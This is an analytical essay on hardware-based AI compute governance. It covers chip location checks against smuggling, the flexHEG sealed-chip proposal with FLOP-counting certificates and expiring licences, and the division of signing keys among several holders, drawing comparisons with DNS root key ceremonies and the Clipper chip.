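Defeating the check itself would require physical access to the chip, which every smuggler has. Because each chip has its own key, the smuggler would bear this cost for every chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, or about $37,500 per chip. If defeating the check cost $1,000 per chip, it would add less than 3% to that price and deter hardly anyone. At $20,000, it would add more than half and change the economics of smuggling. Nobody has published a reliable figure, and the cost probably depends more on how well the manufacturer protects the key than on anything in the bill.

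Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built with smuggled chips can't work because Nvidia won't support or repair them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Losing repairs must make such a site more expensive to run, but buyers would hardly have paid for hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips if they were useless without Nvidia's support.

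A chip can also serve a prohibited user without moving. A critical article from Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would show the same location in both cases. This objection holds, but the article's claim that location tracking is infeasible at scale looks doubtful now that Nvidia plans to require it.

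A separate BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. Overseas data centres need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 scores about 16,000 on the usual export-control measure, so the limit is around 750 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks. Enforcing the rule requires customer records, because a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it.

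The same limit applies to AI safety rules, because a developer in a permitted country can train a prohibited model on chips that pass every location check. The checks also don't cover gaming cards or chips designed in China. They can still help show that a country or company has no more chips than it declared, and help inspectors find the right building to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan to track new chips from the factory needs something like them.

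### Who would know where the chips are

The operator of a working system of location checks would know much more about where the world's AI chips are than Epoch AI could learn from public information. That operator has not yet been chosen.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would run the checks and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. It contrasts the checks with the Clipper chip because a location check can't read what a chip is computing. Having companies run the checks keeps most of the data from the government, but it relies on a chip maker to report its own customers. Nvidia earns money from each sale, so it may not look hard for evidence that would stop future sales.

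CSET proposes a more centralised system, in which one body would know the intended location of each chip, even after several resales, and report any chip that isn't there. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A chip could then still be traced if a reseller went out of business. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also advises BIS to let companies try different methods first, and then to decide after a test period whether to mandate one.

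Having a third party run the checks is a sensible way to address Nvidia's conflict of interest, but it gives foreign customers little protection from the US government, which could withdraw the certification or demand the records. The operator could reduce the risk by storing only whether a chip passed, not its estimated position. But it would still have the register of intended locations, which is more sensitive than the position estimates because a list of where a country keeps its AI chips would be useful to an enemy in a conflict.

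The information would also be one-sided, because the committee's text covers chips sent to foreign countries but not those that stay in the US. Washington could learn where other countries keep their American chips, while those countries would learn nothing about chips in the US. That may be acceptable for an export control, but checks used to verify an international agreement would need a shared operator and would have to cover chips in the US too.

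Location checks can show that a chip is missing, but they can't switch it off. Foster intends to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. That could stop a smuggled chip from working normally, but it would also give whoever issues the licences control over the chips of lawful owners.

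## A sealed chip with a second processor that checks it: the flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure that reacts to interference, together with a second processor that checks what the chip does. This design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, is meant to restrain even an owner who is alone with the hardware. Its main purpose is to let rival governments check each other's AI development without having to find an inspector they both trust. The concept came from David Dalrymple, one of the four authors, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the study.

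### Inside the enclosure

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so all data and instructions pass through it. It encrypts what leaves the enclosure and signs statements with its own secret key. Thousands of sealed chips could therefore work on one training run, and someone tapping the cables between them would see only encrypted data.

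The guarantee processor's firmware expires, for example after three months. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version with valid signatures by then, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip. These updates let the system's operators repair flaws and change rules, but an owner could ignore a new rule until the old firmware expired. An update can also change how long the firmware lasts.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign claims or decrypt models. A harsher version also destroys the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

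The design and code would be open source, which addresses the complaint that most of Nvidia's security software is closed. Inspectors would still have to examine randomly chosen devices to confirm that factories had followed the published design. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements, Dalrymple (2025) adds that the hardware must not contain any covert channel for surveillance. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, supports the same combination of enclosure and processor because purely cryptographic proofs remain "egregiously expensive" for AI.

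### From counts on each chip to one signed claim

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to count a run's FLOP across many chips:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears any earlier work from its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
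3. As the AI chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations, for example by reading the chip's performance counters.
4. When a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that has contributed and each one's count.
5. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already in the log, it keeps the higher count.
6. When the model leaves the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate based on the log.

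The log has to list each chip's work separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's work, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes only about 30 MB.

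The certificate can show that the total is under the cap without revealing the log. For example, 60,000 H100s running at 40% of peak for 29 days perform about 10^21 FLOP each, or 6 × 10^25 in total. The guarantee processors can add up the counts, compare the total with the cap and sign the statement "less than 10^26 FLOP". A rival government can check the signature without learning the exact total, the number of chips or how the model works.

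The count could miss work from an earlier run if that run's results came back into the system as ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or the developer to wait months before using it. They calculate that with a three-month wait, going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in separate capped runs would take at least 30 months.

The guarantee processor must also check that the AI chip did the work it reported, which it could do by recalculating a random sample. Petrie and Aarne want it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. If a developer falsified 1,000 operations, the chance that random checks would miss all of them is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. This estimate assumes that the guarantee processor receives the true data, which depends on where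 engineers connect it.

A certificate for one model doesn't rule out a second, secret training run on the same chips. To rule one out, the owner would combine certificates for everything the data centre did, including idle time, and show that they add up to its full capacity. This would expose a company that claimed to use 80% of a data centre to serve customers while using all of it for training. The check wouldn't reveal other data centres that the company hadn't declared.

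FLOP totals are among the easiest things to check. Checking a rule about how a developer trained a model, such as a ban on a particular technique, requires a record of the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 KB of records a second, or 1 GB a second for 100,000 chips. The chips would have to analyse these records jointly, and nobody has yet shown that software can do this reliably.

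### Checking compliance or enforcing it

The verification-only version of the chip runs whatever its owner wants and can produce signed claims about what it ran. The owner sees each claim and can refuse to hand it over, although a government might punish the refusal. In the version that enforces a ruleset, the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take a model over the cap. Blocking also works against a terrorist group that doesn't fear punishment or a state too powerful to punish.

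Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over how people use the chips. They would therefore require several major states to approve each change to the rules. Verification alone carries much less risk of concentrating power, because it gives governments no new power to stop a computation.

A third version lets an owner lock its chips to a rule for a fixed period. The owner cannot undo the lock during that period and can prove to others that it exists. Two rival states could make matching commitments without giving anyone else control of their chips. They would probably accept this more readily than a permanent ruleset, but each would have to worry about what the other would do when the commitment ended.

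Dalrymple's original idea would have protected privacy better. Chips would enforce the rules automatically without reporting anything, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The 2025 study concludes that early versions can't achieve this. Many safety requirements can't be checked automatically by a chip, and until the enclosures have proved reliable, inspectors will have to visit the devices and will need a register to find them. Much of that privacy would be lost, because the register is the same sensitive list of AI chips that location checks would create.

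### Licences that expire

A ruleset normally applies to everyone, but an authority can use operating licences to treat owners differently. As with the offline licences described earlier, the chip stops when its licence runs out. A narrower version requires a licence only for some activities, such as very large training runs.

Expiry matters because the owner controls what reaches the chip. The owner could block a regulator's command to stop, but can't forge a licence renewal. A licence can also require a minimum firmware version, which makes the owner install the latest rules.

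Licences would stop a smuggled chip from working at the next renewal, which location checks cannot do. If a state says that some of its chips went missing in transit, other states could make sure that nobody licensed those chips again. But the chips would keep working until their current licences expired. With three months left, 1,000 missing H100s could still perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the strictest limit in the proposals for international agreements.

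The authority could also refuse a licence to a political opponent or a competitor's customers. To make this harder, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of several governments, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. They also suggest a minimum set of permitted uses that no licence decision could remove, such as work on small clusters or with models that authorities had already approved. This set would protect ordinary users, but it would be hard to correct if it contained a mistake or if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

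### Keeping models on approved chips

A cap on training doesn't control how people use the finished model, so Petrie and colleagues propose controlled deployment. Under this rule, a model trained above a certain size could leave its chips only in encrypted form, and only approved flexHEG devices could decrypt it. Those devices would run the model only with the required safeguards.

This resembles the earlier example of the university that receives a key after attestation, except that here the rule also binds the developer, which couldn't publish usable weights. Without controlled deployment, a flexHEG system can govern only the models that need the most computation. Its designers hope to use controlled deployment to govern the widespread use of those models too.

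In return, a customer such as a foreign government could run a leading model on its own approved chips, and the developer could neither read its requests nor withdraw the model. Such a customer could have kept using Anthropic's models through the June shutdown, provided its chips didn't depend on expiring licences from the US government.

The public would lose open-weight models above the threshold, along with the independent research they allow. The rule also wouldn't cover models trained on ordinary chips, and open models have been only a few months behind the best closed ones. Controlled deployment could therefore contain the most capable models only if nearly every country able to train them took part.

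### Firmware, a network card or a new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to build a guarantee processor. The times in the table are their 2025 estimates.

| Option | Time needed | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware for existing chips | 2–4 years for a full system, if integration is easy | The component's manufacturer, which must sign the firmware | Existing chips have limited protection against physical attack |
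| A modified network card | 2–4 years, if integration is easy | Data-centre operators and probably chip makers | It isn't on the path between a chip and its memory |
| A processor built into new AI chips | 3.7–7.9 years | The chip maker | Existing chips remain uncovered |

The flexHEG proposal favours the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, for an independent project. Companies other than the chip maker can produce one, and Amazon already uses its own. But most of the chip's traffic doesn't pass through the card. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its memory and 900 GB with neighbouring chips, compared with only 128 GB over the connection that leads to the wider network. The card could request to read the chip's memory directly, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify the response.

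A processor inside the AI chip would get more trustworthy data but would also have more to encrypt. By a rough calculation in the same study, encrypting all traffic between neighbouring chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic would take 11%.

For new chips, the estimate is one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. The designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. New chips will miss that date, and the other two options almost certainly will too.

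Money is a smaller obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 years of one person's work, not counting the work of combining them.

### Which parts exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms for maturity on a four-step scale, as of April 2026. It rates physical inspections, export controls, cloud companies' records and coarse power monitoring as deployable now. Software location checks need engineering but no basic research. FlexHEG claims, on-chip FLOP meters, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences still need research and development. Requiring several parties to approve a training run is speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore among the least mature.

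Several of the components already exist. The H100 has attestation keys and FLOP counters, though its designers meant the counters for debugging. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for security processors. IBM and Private Machines sell devices that respond to tampering and have the highest US government security rating for such equipment.

Those devices protect cryptographic hardware that gives off far less heat than an AI chip. An enclosure for Nvidia's B200 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians can't open an enclosure, it needs spare chips inside or they have to replace the whole unit.

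The prototypes so far cover only part of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use in detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports similar measurements on an Nvidia H200, with sensors from Amodo Design. Both show that the sensors work, but neither is a sealed chip that enforces a rule. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

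Two other proposals avoid the hardest parts of flexHEG. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes adding off-the-shelf equipment to existing data centres and using guards and inspections, so that security doesn't rest on seals and secret keys alone. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording fingerprints of everything entering and leaving a cluster, without any processor that both sides must trust. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Both proposals were still designs on paper, but either could probably be ready sooner than a new chip.

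*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) replaces the single guarantee processor with thousands of small licence-checking blocks spread across the AI chip, so an attacker would have no single component to defeat. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for their own defences. The blocks could stop an unlicensed chip from running but wouldn't prove what a licensed chip had computed.

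### Leaving a trace or disabling the chip

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has interfered with it, while a tamper-responding one erases its keys or disables the chip. No enclosure is completely tamper-proof. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best ones available today, at an unknown cost per device.

Ansari argues that, against companies and criminal groups, regulators only need to make breaking into a chip more expensive than obeying the rule. A state with a specialist laboratory could open individual chips, but opening thousands would be impractical and would leave evidence. Nuclear inspectors similarly try to detect cheating in time rather than make it physically impossible.

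Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on how many chips the violator needs. Suppose a country has 100,000 sealed chips and tampers with 1,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. If inspectors examine 500 chips at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If the country tampers with only one chip, the inspectors will miss it 99.5% of the time. These odds hold only if the country presents all its chips and inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. Recognition isn't certain, since some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated.

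Tamper-evident enclosures suit a cap on large training runs but not controlled deployment, because an attacker who compromises a single chip can steal a model. For controlled deployment, the device must erase its keys before an attacker reaches them. The enclosures also can't stop a state from openly breaking a promise about the future, because it could ignore the inspectors and keep using the chips.

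Tamper-evident enclosures are still the better place to start. They need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and Petrie and Aarne think a version for existing data centres could be ready within one to three years. A false alarm leads only to an inspection. If the enclosures destroyed their chips instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would ruin 100 chips annually in a data centre with 100,000.

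A state could also try to corrupt the devices at the factory instead of opening them one by one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes overseeing production continuously and exhaustively testing a random one in every 1,000 devices. If a batch of 1,000 were corrupted, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one device from it. Customers would also receive devices at random, so nobody could arrange to buy the corrupted ones.

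### Would a state gain by breaking the agreement?

Even good hardware won't preserve a treaty if the parties expect to gain by leaving it. Aarne and Petrie model this with two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe, defecting is worth W × (1 − p) × q. The agreement is stable when this is less than 1.

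The study's main example assumes that victory is worth at most 1.5 times the status quo and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. Defecting is then worse than the status quo if 1.5 × 0.9 × q < 1, which means q must be below 74%. The study's summaries round this to 75%. They also reverse the condition on victory, giving it as "≥ 1.5", although a more valuable victory makes defection more tempting. The appendix with the calculation correctly gives it as at most 1.5.

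This table applies the formula to other values. Each figure is the chance of winning above which a bloc would gain by defecting:

| Value of victory | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the status quo | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 times | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 times | 35% | 37% | 48% |

FlexHEG devices mainly affect q. If the other side notices a violation at once and responds, the first to defect has little advantage and q stays near 50%. Every figure in the bottom row is below 50%, so a government that valued victory at three times the status quo would defect even if its rival detected the violation immediately. Aarne and Petrie say that states which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would value victory at 2 to 10 times the status quo. Their choice of 1.5 assumes that states care much more about keeping what they have than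 about gaining more.

The risk figure is also open to dispute. It draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could also cause lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers. That is reasonable, but the decision to defect would depend on what political leaders believe. If the risk were high enough, the model says that even certain victory wouldn't justify defecting. With victory worth 1.5, that point is a risk of one third. (The appendix prints a formula that would make it two thirds, but this doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

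The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, which makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 68%.

An enforced ruleset may be less stable than verification alone. If a state secretly frees its own chips from the rules, its rivals' chips remain restricted while it builds a lead. Under verification alone, the rivals could respond immediately because their chips were never restricted. Aarne and Petrie see one exception, in which a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage, but they did not find that plausible in 2025. Their argument favours verification alone, which also concentrates less power, although both sides could start racing at full speed once such an agreement collapsed.

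### Older chips and hidden intentions

The millions of AI chips already in use have no such enclosures. According to Petrie and Aarne, the computing power of installed Nvidia chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that continued and every new chip were sealed, today's chips would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. Small hidden sites would still have to be found, and Petrie and colleagues would leave the search for small stocks of old chips and gaming cards to intelligence agencies.

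Developers could also get around a cap by combining several models that each stay below it. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single model of the same total size, and suggest lowering the cap to allow for combined models. Regulators could also look for groups of similar training runs. These measures might work for a while, but they would need revision whenever developers found better ways to combine models.

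If someone uses a model to search a program for flaws, nothing in the computation shows whether that person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, and better engineering won't change that. A rule that blocked all such searches would also block the ones meant for repairs.

A flexHEG device could ensure that a safety filter runs on every request, but the filter would judge intent no better than a custodian's filters do. A regulator could instead require a licence to use models with strong hacking abilities, and the devices could block unlicensed use. Someone would still have to decide which security researchers to trust.

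## Dividing the signing keys among several institutions

A flexHEG chip is built to resist tampering by its owner, but it would accept any rule, licence or firmware update with a valid signature. Anyone who held the signing key, stole it or could give its holder orders would therefore have power over every covered chip. Designers can limit this power by dividing the key among several institutions. A violator could then no longer get a false permission by stealing or buying one key, though the chip itself would be no harder to break open.

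### How several holders make one signature

In the simplest arrangement, the chip stores seven public keys and accepts an update only if it is signed with at least five of the matching secret keys. A threshold signature gives the same protection with a single public key. Each of n holders has a share of the secret key, and any t of them can sign together, but no fewer.

The method works because it takes two points to fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is 20. A dealer draws the line y = 20 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Holder A receives the height at x = 1, which is 23, and holder B the height at x = 2, which is 26. Together they can calculate 2 × 23 − 26 = 20. A alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through A's point can have any height at x = 0. For a threshold of five, the dealer uses a curve that takes five points to fix.

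The holders can also sign without reassembling the secret. In a simplified version, the signature is the secret multiplied by the message, so the signature on the message 5 is 100. A computes 23 × 5 = 115, B computes 26 × 5 = 130, and anyone can combine the results as 2 × 115 − 130 = 100. An outsider could recover this secret by dividing the signature by 5, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that no computer can feasibly reverse. Holders can also create their shares jointly, without a dealer who knows the secret. The chip receives one ordinary signature, which usually doesn't show who took part, so the holders need a separate record to be accountable for their decisions.

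### Five signatures out of seven

Suppose each of seven holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would sign an abusive rule because of bribery, hacking or pressure. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least five are corrupt is

21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7 ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.02%. (There are 21 ways to choose five holders from seven.) With a single holder, the chance is 10%.

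Holders can also fail by not signing. If each is unavailable or unwilling 10% of the time, three or more will be missing, and so block a needed update, about 2.6% of the time. The table compares other arrangements under the same assumptions:

| Signatures needed | Corrupt holders can sign | A needed update is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
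| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Five of seven is better than a single holder on both counts. A higher threshold gives more protection against abuse and less against deadlock.

For licences, however, holders may abuse their keys by refusing to sign. If a chip needs five of seven signatures to keep running, any three holders can stop it. Under the earlier alternative, where a licence from any one of seven governments is enough, stopping the chip would require all seven to refuse. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all do is one in ten million. But a violator would then need only one lenient government, and if each has a 10% chance of being lenient, the chance that at least one is lenient is 52%.

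Expiring firmware makes deadlock more dangerous. If three of seven holders refused to sign any update for three months, every chip that depended on those updates would stop working. A minority too small to pass a rule could threaten such a shutdown to get its way.

### When the holders are allied

These figures depend on the holders being independent. Suppose three of the seven always act together, and this bloc has a 10% chance of being corrupt. An abusive update then needs the bloc and two of the other four, which happens 0.5% of the time, about 30 times as often as before. The chance of a blocked update rises from 2.6% to 10.3%, because the bloc can stop an update by itself. If five of the seven are allied, the chances of an abusive update and of a blocked one are both 10%, the same as with one holder.

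Holders without political ties can fail together too. They might all keep their shares in the same model of device, with the same flaw. If there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises every holder, the risk of abuse can't fall below 1%, however many holders there are, so it's more useful to choose holders who differ than to add more. The Chinese government would see seven governments from one military alliance as much like a single holder, even if their own citizens saw a real division of power.

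### The key to the internet's names

Since 2010, a group of key holders has guarded the root key of the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers can check the system's answers using digital signatures, and the chain of signatures leads up to this key. IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that manages the internet's central registries, keeps the key in two facilities, in Virginia and California.

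IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that contains the root zone's key-signing key. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and recovery requires five of them. No holder may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each facility has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that the fourteen now serving come from thirteen countries and lists only one as American.

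About every three months, officers travel to one of the facilities and take smart cards out of safe-deposit boxes. Three cards activate the device, which signs the keys for a later quarter. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the card holders, explains that the device can destroy its key if it detects tampering and that outside witnesses attend to maintain public trust.

The first of two serious tests of the arrangement in 2020 came in February, when a lock failed on a safe in California. One of the officers recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three of them were able to stay while a locksmith spent two days drilling the safe open. IANA (2020) reported that the ceremony took place four days late. The delay did no harm because the signatures were for a later period.

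Then the pandemic kept the holders at home. IANA planned a ceremony attended only by staff. They would use three officers' credentials, after either receiving the officers' box keys or drilling the boxes open. On a mailing list for network operators, Myasoedov (2020) objected that opening the boxes without the holders "will shatter confidence in TCR model" (TCR is the holders' official title). Four holders eventually sent in their keys and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the staff signed for three calendar quarters at once, which reduced the need for another ceremony that year.

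If each of seven officers independently missed 10% of ceremonies, fewer than three would be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years at four a year. IANA gave up on gathering the officers for its forty-first ceremony, which shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail.

The quorum for the root key depends partly on the operator keeping its word. The officers hold keys to the boxes containing the cards, but the cards and the signing devices stay in the operator's buildings. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open on film if the officers can't attend before the current signatures expire. If neither facility is usable, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option the US government once considered, would have divided the root key itself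 among several operators. Staff at one operator could not then have acted alone, but an emergency that kept enough operators from working would have left nobody able to sign.

The record is still good. ICANN (2024) announced the fourteenth consecutive annual audit of the key's management without an exception. These audits check whether the operator followed its rules, which include the emergency procedure. A new key took over on 11 October 2026 as part of what Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe as a multi-year process. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned but was looking into reports of some affected systems. A chip authority whose key had been stolen would have to make a similar change across millions of devices, probably in a hurry.

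The officers' job is also much easier than a chip authority's would be. They only confirm that staff follow a published script when using a key. Holders of a chip key would have to decide what people may compute, and would come under far more pressure.

### Clipper's two agencies

The Clipper chip of 1993 also had a divided key, but the holders were much less independent. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let US agencies decrypt them under an authorised wiretap. Each chip had a unique 80-bit key, which the government split into two parts so that neither part alone helped decrypt a call.

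The White House (1994) approved the system as a voluntary federal standard and named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury as holders of the two parts. This is a 2-of-2 quorum in the table above, which would reduce a 10% risk of corruption to 1% if the agencies were independent. The split protected against a thief or a dishonest employee in one agency. But both agencies answered to the same president, so it offered little protection against the government itself, which many critics feared.

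The government seems to have recognised the problem. In answers to the Senate, NIST wrote that a working group was looking at key holders outside the Cabinet departments. That would have helped, but it wouldn't have satisfied foreign buyers or people who objected to any government access. The government abandoned the programme after a fierce backlash. By 1996, the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* used "escrow" in a much broader sense, which included companies keeping spare keys in case they lost their own.

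### Back doors and kill switches

Clipper came up again in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded documentation of an alleged back door that could serve as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. On 6 August, MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, had denied that any back door existed.

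Reber's statement, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued that such controls should never exist. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and cars as well as AI data centres. A built-in way to disable them would be a single point of failure that attackers could find and use against everyone. Good security uses several layers so that no one flaw brings down a system. The law requires companies to fix weaknesses, so Reber thought it would be perverse to order them to create one. Researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper, and users trusted it less simply because it had a back door. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He accepted optional software that the customer controls, but not a hardware feature that the customer can't remove.

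Much of this objection is right. Dividing the key wouldn't address the technical part, because every chip would use the same code to check signatures, and an attacker who found a flaw in that code wouldn't need any of the seven key holders. The risk is smaller if only data-centre AI chips contain the mechanism. A fault wouldn't directly affect a hospital's scanner, though it could stop a service the hospital depends on.

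The objection is weaker against mechanisms that can't stop a chip. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) cites software experts who thought Nvidia could check locations without compromising security. Nvidia's later plan to make its tracking software compulsory for overseas neoclouds is also hard to reconcile with its defence of optional tools.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act overstate its protection against kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the quoted clause says only that the bill must not be read as requiring one. Another law could still require one, and Foster's planned licensing bill shows that this worry is realistic.

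Beijing's suspicion that Nvidia has installed a back door is also hard to dispel, because outsiders can't confirm a denial while most of Nvidia's security software is closed. According to Reuters, the issue came up again in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China.

Signing power could also be abused for political ends, even without a hidden flaw. A government that obtained it to prevent biological weapons could use it to require a filter on political speech, or to threaten another country's hospitals and businesses with a shutdown. The main safeguard that Petrie and colleagues propose, approval of each rule by several major states, would make it hard for one state to pursue its own political aims. But if five of seven states wanted to make models refuse to help dissidents, the quorum would allow it.

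### What limits abuse

The open design and random inspections planned for flexHEG are the best protection against a secret back door, because a government could check for one instead of trusting the manufacturer's denial. They don't prevent abuse that happens in public, such as a censorship rule with five valid signatures.

The verification-only version limits abuse more directly, since it can't block a computation, but it could make existing coercion easier. A government that now has to send inspectors could instead demand a signed claim from every data centre each week and punish those that refused. The designers would prefer chips without forced updates, so that a later government couldn't use an update to make them block computations.

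Dalrymple's original proposal had a more ambitious safeguard, in which the first ruleset would restrict all later ones. For example, no update could ever make chips report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "back door" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, and write a permanent layer of firmware without mistakes. The people with power over the rules also might not agree to limit that power.

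The minimum set of uses that no licence decision could remove is more practical. Chips could confirm that they belong to a small, permitted cluster by checking that the cluster has only a slow connection to the outside. If authorities also permanently approved common scientific simulations and most popular models with their safeguards, most chips that only run models would need no licence, and a deadlock among the key holders would mainly affect developers. Refusing to sign would then be a much weaker threat. But authorities could not revoke these approvals, so they would have good reason to grant few of them.

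Nobody can set off flexHEG's tamper response remotely, so a hacker or government can't use it to ruin a rival's chips permanently. A licence required for all use can still act as a remote off-switch, because the chip stops working when the licence expires, but a new licence can restart it.

Location restrictions could also become an off-switch. If a chip works only after a trusted server confirms its position, whoever runs the server can stop the chip by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server, so that the operator can't single out one owner, and letting chips use servers from several states. They also want authorities to be able to prove how they have used their powers. A licence proves that an authority issued it, but proving that an authority didn't issue one is much harder.

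### What a divided key leaves concentrated

Seven institutions that share a signing key still depend on the companies that design and make the chips. The designer writes the code that counts or checks the signatures, and the factory installs the first public key and the first rules. Either could secretly add another key. Publishing the design and testing finished chips at random make this riskier for them, but the institutions must still trust a few companies and the experts who examine their work. Checking firmware updates also takes expertise that few officials have, so an institution without its own engineers may sign whatever the others recommend.

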